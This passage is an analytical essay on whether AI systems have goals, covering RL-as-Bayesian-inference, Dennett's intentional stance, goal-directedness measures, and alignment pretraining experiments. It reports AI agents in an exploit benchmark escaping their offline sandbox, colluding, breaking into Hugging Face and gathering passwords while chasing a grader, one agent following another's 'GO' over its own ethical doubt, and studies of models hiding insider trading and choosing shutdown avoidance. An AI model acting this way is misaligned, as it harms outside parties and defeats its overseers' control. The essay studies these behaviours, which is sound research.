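The first term is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one with zero divergence from *π*\*, which is *π*\* itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for AI agents, includes a version of this proof.

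Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior. The evidence can be pictured as approval by a reviewer who passes all of the base model's polite answers but only 1.8% of its rude ones. That 1.8% is e⁻⁴, so polite answers are again 54.6 times as likely to pass. If 9,000 of 10,000 answers are rude, the reviewer approves about 165 rude answers and all 1,000 polite ones, so 86% of the approved answers are polite. The policy that maximises reward under the penalty is therefore also a prediction, because it gives the probability of each answer from the base model, given that the reviewer approved it.

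The reviewer could get these answers without retraining the model by discarding the rejected ones. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of filtering as another way to approximate the same posterior.

The calculation is the same if *x* is a whole series of actions by an agent and the reward is for booking the cheapest flight. One person can describe the best policy as maximising reward under a penalty, and another as predicting what the base model would do, given evidence of success. Because both are describing the same policy, neither can use the description alone to show that the other is wrong about the agent's goals.

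Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models, because it leads to collapse without the penalty, while some related methods that match a target distribution work well and are not reinforcement learning. This is a good reason for engineers to think in terms of target distributions, but it is irrelevant to whether the resulting model has goals, since the reward is still part of the target's definition.

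The Bayesian description is also more informative here than it usually is for brains, because researchers don't have to guess the prior. They can measure the base model's probabilities, and they know the reward and *β*. Suppose the 10% of answers that are polite split into 8% formal and 2% friendly, with the same reward for both. At the optimum, formal answers should still be four times as common as friendly ones, at about 69% and 17%. A trained model that was mostly friendly would not be at this optimum under either description.

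### What the equivalence leaves open

The result is about the best possible policy, and real training may stop well short of it. Korbak and colleagues note that a network may not be able to represent the exact posterior. They also mention that during training on human preferences, reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the base model, which their account doesn't yet explain. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the model has diverged from the base model by a certain amount.

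Some penalties are also very weak. Taken at face value, the OLMo 2 figures given earlier (a reward of 10 for success and a coefficient of 0.01) imply that the optimal model's odds of success are e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the base model's. The optimal model would almost always succeed at any task the base model had even a tiny chance of completing, and the base model would affect only which successful attempt it made. The training method may rescale rewards, which would change the number but probably not the conclusion. No real training run reaches this optimum, so a trained model's behavior depends on the path that training took, which the formula doesn't describe.

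Even models that reach the optimum could work differently inside. Two networks might both give polite answers 86% of the time, one because it has picked up a habit of polite phrasing and the other because it works out what the reviewer is likely to approve and writes that. If we then tell both that a new reviewer prefers blunt answers, the first stays polite and the second turns blunt. Whether training produces networks that seek reward, like the second, is an empirical question, discussed later with particular threat models.

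## Whether calling a system goal-directed rules anything out

Any behaviour can be rewritten as the pursuit of a goal, just as easily as any goal can be rewritten as a prediction. So people who say that an AI system wants something, like people who say that it only predicts, have to say what the system would not do.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work from its parts and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we work from what its makers built it to do. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, without knowing what is inside. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

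People predict both each other and chess programs in this way. A player who has never seen a program's code can still be fairly sure that it won't leave its queen where a pawn can take it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this is useful for predicting its behaviour. The definition of "goal-directed" given at the start follows the same idea.

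How useful the intentional stance is, though, depends on how well we could predict the system without it. If we say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18, we will correctly predict that the heating will come on, but we could predict that from the instruction leaflet too. Writers have long disagreed about whether thermostats are agents or merely behave as if they were, and the question becomes less pressing because the intentional stance adds so little here. It adds a great deal with the chess program, since hardly anyone could predict the next move from the code.

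### Every behaviour is optimal for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turned part of Dennett's idea into mathematics. They describe a system only by how likely it is to take each action after any series of inputs. To interpret the system, an observer imagines an environment that responds to its actions and sometimes produces a "success". The environment represents the system's beliefs about its surroundings, and success represents its goal. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in that environment. The imagined environment needn't resemble the real one, because beliefs can be false.

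They show that every system has a permissible interpretation. Suppose a lift has jammed between the third and fourth floors. We can say it keeps still because it believes the slightest movement would make success impossible. If it drops one floor at noon, we can say it always believed that doing so was its only chance of success. We can interpret any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances this way. For a system that acts at random, we can imagine an environment in which nothing it does affects its chances of success, so every action is equally good.

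Requiring the system's supposed beliefs to change sensibly as it learns doesn't exclude such interpretations. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a behaviour is optimal for one set of beliefs, then after new evidence it is still optimal for an updated set. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system also assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. (Someone who needs just one copy of a letter to arrive should plan the second copy as if the first were lost, even if it probably wasn't, because otherwise the second copy makes no difference.) The result can fail for systems with limited memory, but that limit is an extra assumption about the system.

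Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar argument in 2018 about utility functions. If we assign a utility of 1 to the full history of what a system does and 0 to every other history, the system maximises utility, even if it is a robot that only twitches. Shah was answering people who argued that advanced AI would have consistent preferences, would therefore maximise some utility function, and would therefore pursue goals in a dangerous way. The last step doesn't follow, because every system maximises some utility function in this sense, so the fact that an AI does so is no evidence that it is goal-directed.

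These interpretations fit every behaviour but can't be used to predict any. Nobody could have written down the lift's belief about noon before noon, so the interpretations don't make the lift goal-directed under a definition that requires good predictions. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that explaining behaviour this way will rarely if ever be fruitful. Their framework doesn't yet include a way to tell which interpretations are better than others, and they suspect that the answer depends on the limits on what real agents can remember and work out.

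### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese to the left or right. The mouse can see where the cheese is and turns one way or the other. They measure how goal-directed the mouse is towards the cheese in these steps.

First, they choose a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Next, they work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence, from always succeeding to always failing. At each level they assume as little as possible, by taking the most random behaviour that succeeds that often. For a single choice, the probability of turning towards the cheese is

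$$q = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where *β* measures competence. A *β* of 0 gives 50%, and a *β* of ln 3, about 1.10, gives 90%. They then pick the *β* that best predicts the real mouse, and compare its average log loss with that of a coin toss. The difference is the score, in units called nats, which are what log loss comes in when the logarithms are natural ones.

For a mouse that turns towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best prediction is *q* = 0.9. Its average loss is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325. A prediction of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.37.

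| Turns towards cheese | Loss of best goal-based prediction | Loss of coin toss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.37 |

In the last row, a mouse that avoids cheese 90% of the time scores as highly as one that seeks it, because *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and that anyone who prefers to can give avoiders' scores a minus sign. Scoring avoiders highly seems reasonable, since the cheese explains what they do. But a high score shows only that a system's behaviour depends on something, not that the system wants it.

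The score also measures evidence for the goal against pure chance. With a score of 0.37, each turn multiplies the odds in favour of the goal by about 1.4 on a typical trial, and ten turns multiply them by about forty.

Unlike Shah's utility function, this measure does rule things out, because the researcher must choose which outcomes count before scoring the system. If the outcomes include the system's own actions, any predictable system can get the maximum score, because it can be described as wanting to act exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues leave the actions out for this reason, and they note that scoring a language model for goals about its own text would not be very insightful. They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect. An ordinary weather model scores zero for tomorrow's rain, however good its forecasts are, while the version with cloud-seeding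 aircraft could score well.

They tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff, with a wind that sometimes blew it towards the edge. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell as they made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to as many as four, because reaching a big target is less impressive. But the score stayed high when they had the computer search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its route better than the goal they had given it. Such a search can therefore find a narrower goal than the one the designers set.

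However, comparing a system only with pure chance is a weak test of whether it is goal-directed. A ball rolling downhill scores well for reaching the bottom when compared with a ball that moves at random. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese out of fixed habit gets the same score as one that would dig a tunnel to the cheese if its corridor were blocked. To tell the two mice apart, an observer has to block the corridor and see what each one does.

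### Which goal, and in which box?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with problem cases involving the mouse in a box. If the box contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese and a mouse wandering about both score zero. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, no behaviour can score above zero.

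These are fair points about a single experiment, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. The obvious remedy is to put the mouse in a box where its choices affect the outcome.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would accept cream cheese. Some of these questions have answers, since a mouse that wants to stop being hungry should take bread, and one that wants only cheese should leave it. But the measure won't distinguish between these two goals if the mouse only ever meets cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect one outcome only by way of another, the system scores at least as highly for the nearer outcome as for the further one. If the mouse's turns affect its hunger only through the cheese,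 it will score at least as highly for getting cheese as for being full.

The objection about a second mouse is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away, that mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To tell which, we have to model what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of choices. The problem is realistic because AI agents increasingly work in groups.

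Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, not an underlying property of the system. The first part is right, but speed also depends on what it is measured against, and two police officers who measure it against the same thing will still agree about who was speeding. Similarly, once researchers have fixed the box, the outcomes and the rival, the mouse's score is not a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, as long as people state the assumptions.

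### Looking inside for a goal

If a system's behaviour is consistent with several goals, a natural next step is to look inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define goal-directedness as how likely a behaviour would be if someone had picked a reward at random and optimised for it, divided by how likely it would be under a less goal-directed way of picking behaviours. They estimate this ratio with a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples. In their language model test, the classifier learned to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model's last round of training had penalised errors on every token or on just one token per text. It also worked on models trained on a different set of problems.

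Training on one token in each text was intended as a proxy for training towards a distant goal. Being trained this way is very different from wanting something, and the classifier may have learned only to recognise sparse penalties.

Rajcic and Søgaard got a negative result from a simpler test. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and gave the networks' raw weights to a classifier. The classifier did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. They take this as a sign that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. They may be right, but sorting points into two groups barely counts as a goal, and a network's weights are harder to interpret than its activity while it works.

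Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, text maps of square grids between 7 and 15 cells wide, with anything from no walls to a full maze. The model had to reach a goal square one step at a time. It made about 97% of its moves along a shortest path on the smallest grids, 79% on the largest, and 67% in full mazes. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as drifting to the right.

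They then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A system whose only goal was to reach the goal square would have ignored the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Anyone who knew how often keys matter in games could have predicted this error from the training text, much as with the riddle about the surgeon.

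Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It labelled around 70% of the cells correctly, and on average it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A move that is wrong on the real grid might still be sensible on the grid as the model represents it, and on average 58% of the model's wrong moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid.

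This is the kind of evidence the trivial interpretations lack, because the belief comes from the model's internal activity and not from the move it is supposed to explain. But it is weaker than it looks, because with only four possible moves, some wrong ones will match a blurry map by chance. Across all moves, the reconstructed map also fit worse than the real grid, with about 82.5% of moves optimal compared with 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the blur, and show that the fit improves if the model and the goal may each be in any of several likely places. But adding places would improve the fit anyway, since each one gives a move another chance to count as optimal.

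The evidence that the internal map guides the model's moves is also thin. If it does, altering the map should alter the moves. But when Arghal and colleagues changed the activity in a single layer of the network, at the places where they had read the map, it had little effect. They could change the model's moves only by intervening in all the layers at once.

Others doubt that examining a system's internals is worth much on its own. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, asked AI agents to predict how a model's behaviour would change if someone edited its prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that had only read the transcript. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods of finding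 beliefs and desires in a model's internals are too fragile and need grounding in behaviour. For now, the main test of a claim about a system's goals is how the system behaves when someone changes its situation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline. Instead, they got onto the internet, exchanged messages, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of solutions.

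In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". This description rules something out, because an agent that wants the solution should stop once it has it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, says that most agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, and many went on working for days afterwards.

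In the later report, the goal is instead to pass the grader, the program that scores the test. Some agents had found ExploitGym's published paper and code, which require an agent to find the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. One agent posted a warning that the flag alone might not be enough. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the method, so the agents' extra work didn't improve their scores.

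This might look like the trick with the lift. The agents did something that earned them nothing, so OpenAI supplied a false belief that made it rational. The difference is that there is separate evidence for the belief. The agents had read the published code and written to each other about it. Their messages may not reveal everything that went on inside the models, but OpenAI didn't have to infer the belief from the break-in alone. It did propose the goal after the event, however, and a proper test would be to change the belief. Here is what four explanations predict:

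| Explanation | The agent has the flag but has read that the method counts too | The agent has the flag and learns that only the flag counts |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the flag | Stops | Stops |
| It wants to pass the grader | Goes on | Stops |
| Training made it persist at hard tasks, whatever the grader checks | Goes on | Goes on |
| It is a statistical system | No prediction | No prediction |

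The incident covers only the first column. It counts against the simplest version of OpenAI's first explanation, but it doesn't distinguish the second from the third. Researchers can distinguish those two by giving models contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards, and *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* mentions such an experiment.

The third explanation takes the design stance, and it has some support. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Agents that never give up would be expected to spend most of their time on the impossible tasks, but so would agents that badly want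 to pass.

The agents also did not all behave alike. Some saw what the others were doing and declined to join in, writing that it was clearly unethical. One paused over whether to run unauthorised code, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. "It wants to pass the grader" is wrong about these last agents, at least at that point. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that such an AI has goals at several levels: to succeed at its current task, to do the kinds of things that led to success before, and to gain capabilities that are useful in general. That fits the incident better, but this is to be expected, since three goals can cover more behaviour than one. The account can't be tested until someone specifies which goal takes priority when they conflict.

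### Arguing about how to describe it

The writer Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a "civilization" and, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), nicknamed individual agents after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome. The names make the story easier to follow, but they don't seem to help predict what any agent would do.

More modest claims of this kind are easier to defend. The blogger Goedecke accepts that human and statistical descriptions of AIs are both consistent with the facts, but argues that treating AIs as human-like predicts their behaviour much better than treating them as "stochastic parrots". The table above partly supports this. Someone who thought of the agents as trying to pass a test could have guessed that they would look up how it was marked, as students do. Knowing only that the agents output probable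 tokens gives no reason to expect this or any other behaviour.

That comparison is a little unfair to the critics, because the best of them go beyond the bare statement. In an article published by VUB, the Free University of Brussels, the mathematician Ann Dooms says that the agents didn't develop malicious intentions but operated within an inadequate system of scoring and detection. Her explanation predicts that better scoring and detection would have changed what they did. She adds that the undesirable actions improved the agents' scores. That is a good account of how the habit could have arisen in training, though the break-in brought no extra score.

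Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, criticizes people in the industry who treat the intentional stance as the only explanation worth having. Salvaggio accepts the stance itself, often uses it, and says that asking what a model is trying to do can be useful. But these people describe models as "grown, not built", which in Salvaggio's view moves responsibility from the companies that design the models to the models themselves. Asking what the designers were trying to get the model to do shows where the "trying" came from.

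The complaint about responsibility is sound, but it concerns how people use the description. If a dog bites a postman because it wants to protect the house, the owner is still to blame for leaving the gate open. OpenAI's own report attributes the break-in partly to agents reasoning about the grader and partly to the company's decision to run the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products.

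The design stance also explains why some models did this much more than others, which the intentional stance doesn't. In an earlier Cybernetic Forests essay, *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Salvaggio notes that about 95% of the agents involved came from a single internal model, though the figure would mean more if we knew how many agents of each model OpenAI was running. If that model wanted to pass the grader more than the others did, the reason has to lie in how OpenAI built and trained it.

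### Whose goal is it?

Even if the agents had a goal, it may not have been their own. Shkolnikov (2026) raises this question about deception in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, which starts with a machine that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the machine announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other determines whether it announces that it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will break the law and hide it. A transcript of this would look deceitful, even though the first statement had no influence on the second.

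Shkolnikov then tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to see what lay behind similar transcripts. In one setting, a model played an automated trader that had acted on a secret tip and now had to say whether it had received one. It leaned more towards hiding the tip when its manager didn't already know about it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. A coin-tossing machine would show no such difference, so what the listener knows does affect these models' answers. But the size of the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question, and it shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 point for Qwen when the question was framed negatively.

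Another experiment tested where the strategy of hiding the tip came from. Some prompts gave the model the goal of protecting its gains and a reason why honesty would have bad consequences. Others also told it to pass the trade off as the result of public analysis. The added instruction raised the preference for hiding the tip by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so giving a model the goal was far from equivalent to giving it the strategy. Shkolnikov points out that a model that hid the tip without being told to could have learned this from its training text.

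Shkolnikov reserves "agency" for behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and argues that behaviour alone can't establish agency. Training and prompts fully determine how a model responds, apart from some randomness in sampling, so the objective could always have come from outside. In the Hugging Face incident, Shkolnikov argues, the prompt supplied the objective, and the surrounding software kept calling the model until the task was over. On this view, the incident is strong evidence of capability and of a risk to control, but not of malicious or deceptive agency.

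The argument shows that we can't tell from behaviour where an objective came from. But then the claim that "the objective isn't the model's own" may not rule anything out either. Shkolnikov does offer one test: if a model stops pursuing a task when someone removes the surrounding software, the objective came from outside. According to the paper, the model carrying on would establish nothing by itself. But if stopping is evidence that the objective came from outside, carrying on must be at least weak evidence that it didn't.

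In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026) draws the distinction differently. He agrees that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but he argues that these are externally imposed, while living things have purposes of their own. He doesn't think having purposes of one's own requires biology, and he sees tiny hints that AI systems could develop in that direction.

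While things go to plan, a system pursuing its own goal may act no differently from one pursuing someone else's. A burglar working for a client and a burglar working alone will open the same safe, but only the hired one will stop if the client calls off the job. The philosopher Boudry expects roughly this kind of difference between AI systems and evolved creatures. On Boudry's account, AI systems have pre-programmed objectives and no stake in their own continuation, whereas evolved agents keep their goals across different contexts and resist interference.

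OpenAI found that when it reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A goal that nearly disappears when the instructions change does not hold across contexts. According to Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, consistency and unity of purpose help make a system more of an agent, and engineers have to build or train them in. The agent that dropped its objection when it read "GO" had little of either.

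But a system with externally imposed goals can still disobey. Shea holds that current systems lack purposes of their own even when they pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to collect passwords for each other. An agent without a stake in its own survival can also resist being stopped if stopping would keep it from finishing its task. Similarly, the hired burglar may stay to open the safe after the client calls off the job, because the fee depends on it.

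## What the training objective has correctly predicted about language models

The training reading has led to more successful predictions than the other four readings of "it is a predictor". Combined with facts about the training text, such as which sentences are common in it, this reading implies that a model should make certain mistakes and pick up certain habits. Researchers have tested both implications and mostly found the expected results.

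### Working out where a model should fail

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed studying language models as biologists study animals, by asking what problem they were shaped to solve. (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it.) For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, while scrub jays rely much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only this could guess that nutcrackers have the better memory for places, and experiments show that they do.

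The team calls next-word prediction the system's goal, but by "goal" they mean the task that training selected for, not something the system itself aims at.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". To decode a message, you move each letter back. This works the same way for common and rare messages, so "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" should be exactly as easy to decode as the same question ending in "own".

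For a system trained to predict text, though, the owl should be harder. McCoy and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, which here gives

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is as a piece of text. For someone who has mastered the cipher, the first factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the second doesn't matter. But a neural network's grasp of the cipher is unlikely to be perfect.

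Suppose a model is decoding "bjy", and its rough grasp of the cipher makes "owl" fit 20 times as well as "own". If "own" is 1,000 times as common at the end of that sentence, the model will favour "own" by 50 to 1. If a much better grasp of the cipher makes "owl" fit 100,000 times as well, the model will favour "owl" by 100 to 1. The effect should therefore shrink as models get better at a task, and last longest on hard examples.

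The argument doesn't require the model to multiply these two factors internally. In Marr's terms, it concerns the problem and not the procedure.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is unlikely text and when the task is rare on the internet. They also expected unlikely inputs to lower performance, but less often. They claimed only that some things are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them.

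### Likely and unlikely sentences

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models in 2023. They took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices and made a less likely version of each by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length. They then shuffled most of the words in that version to make a third, very unlikely one. One original sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Its second version was "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and its third was "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

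With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. On the equally mechanical task of putting a reversed list of words back in order, it got 97% of the likely sentences right and 53% of the unlikely ones. Both models could spell more than 99% of the words in a separate test, so poor spelling doesn't explain the errors.

The team also predicted that the models would mistakenly replace odd words with more ordinary ones. To test this, they changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but odd one, encoded the result, and asked the models to decode it. GPT-4 turned "chanted for security reasons" into "changed for security reasons", and a plan to collaborate with otters into one to collaborate with others. Both models gave the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. This prediction was riskier than predicting a drop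 in accuracy, because there are many ways to get a word wrong and only one of them restores the ordinary sentence.

### Common and rare tasks

A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so there are 25 possible shifts. In a large sample of web text, 13 is by far the most common, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers. The next most common are 1, the simplest example, and 3, which Julius Caesar used. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences encoded with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. With every other shift it decoded fewer than 3%.

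The model's failures included a shift of 2, which is hard to explain by difficulty, because a person who can move letters back by one place or by three can also move them back by two. The rival account, that the model had learned the general rule for shift ciphers, wrongly predicted that it would succeed at this shift.

The training account's predictions weren't all correct either. If only frequency mattered, GPT-4 should have done best with a shift of 13, but it didn't. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its training text may have differed from their sample, or that shifts of 1 and 3 appear more often in explanations of how ciphers work. Either could be true, but they proposed both after seeing the result.

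Their sorting experiment has a better control. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. For numbers, people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. The difficulty of working backwards therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap with words.

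*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the paper, added three more models. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, though its accuracy still jumped at a shift of 13, and Gemini 1.0 failed at decoding regardless of the sentence. McCoy, Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that other kinds of training might produce the same effects. Any system that models text would probably favour likely sentences, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do worse at rare tasks. The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that these models had learned general rules for the tasks, but they don't show that next-word prediction in particular was the cause.

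### What happened with later models

Later models have had far more reinforcement learning than GPT-4. An early example was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, which was trained to work through problems in a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tests. On shift ciphers, o1 did much better than GPT-4, but it still decoded 92% of the likeliest sentences and only 47% of the unlikeliest.

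On the original tests, o1 did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, partly because its scores on several tests were nearly perfect. The team therefore made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded a shift of 12 about as well as a shift of 13 when the sentence was likely, but less well when the sentence was unlikely. Based on the owl example, one would expect roughly these results from a model with a better but still imperfect grasp of the task.

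Some tasks took o1 more reasoning even though it got nearly everything right. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters.

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on shift ciphers. With a shift of 3, it decoded all of the texts made of real words but only 28% of those made of random letters. In another version, they asked it to write a table showing how each letter should change before giving its answer. All the tables it produced in a usable format were correct. Yet with a shift of 6, only 10% of its answers were right for real words and none were right for random strings (encoding and decoding combined). GPT-4o could therefore state the rule correctly and still fail to follow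 it. Random strings also break into unusual tokens, which may explain part of the gap between random strings and real words.

More recent reasoning models had little trouble with rare shifts. In *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini, a successor to o1, averaged between 94% and 98% across all 25 shifts with a simple prompt, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. The older Llama 3.1 405B averaged 44%. But Chen and colleagues used only single words that are common in web text, so their results can't show whether o3-mini still has trouble with unlikely answers.

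The cipher errors reported in 2023 did not show that a text predictor could never do serious reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. McCoy and colleagues' comparison is unaffected, since a model can solve a research problem and still be slightly more likely to make a mistake decoding a cipher when the answer is an improbable sentence.

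### Training on stories about AI

The other prediction, which is closer to the question of goals, is that a model that learns to continue text about AI might behave like the systems in that text when told that it is an AI assistant. Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive their makers or resist being switched off. Researchers call it self-fulfilling misalignment when a model learns from such text to act against what its developers intend.

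Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. One version got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. These systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

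They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad option was always an action, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that would help with a wide range of goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues left the rest out of the documents to see whether any effect would carry over to them. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

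| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time. Both 45% and 51% are close to that, so they are weak evidence that either model was disposed to misbehave. The extra documents about bad behaviour also made no difference in the situations they didn't cover. The drop to 9% and 6% is much harder to attribute to chance or memorised answers, because it was just as clear in the held-back situations. The filtered model also made fewer bad choices in both columns, as the hypothesis predicts.

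### How much later training removes

Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference tuning. When they prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary text made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the one trained with extra documents about good behaviour did so 9% of the time. Post-training narrowed the gap between them from 36 percentage points, measured with a plainer prompt, to 25, leaving most of it in place.

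Developers could get this benefit for an existing model without retraining it from scratch. In another test, Tice and colleagues added the documents about good behaviour only in the last 1% of base training. After post-training, that model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout.

Contrary to the simple prediction, the model with extra documents about bad behaviour was better behaved after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen more of some bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to remove. They cite earlier work on toxic text that found something similar. But if more bad text can make the final model either worse or better, the hypothesis is incomplete without a rule for when each will happen. They found that bad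 documents had a lasting effect when added late in training, so timing might be part of that rule.

In other respects the study meets the conditions for empirical content fairly well. The hypothesis existed before the experiment, and Tice and colleagues chose each model's training text, so they didn't have to guess what was in it. The difference between 34% and 9% also doesn't fit either of two rival accounts. If post-training alone set a model's dispositions, models with identical post-training should have behaved alike. If models chose to avoid shutdown just because staying on is useful for almost any goal, the text about AI in their training data shouldn't have mattered much.

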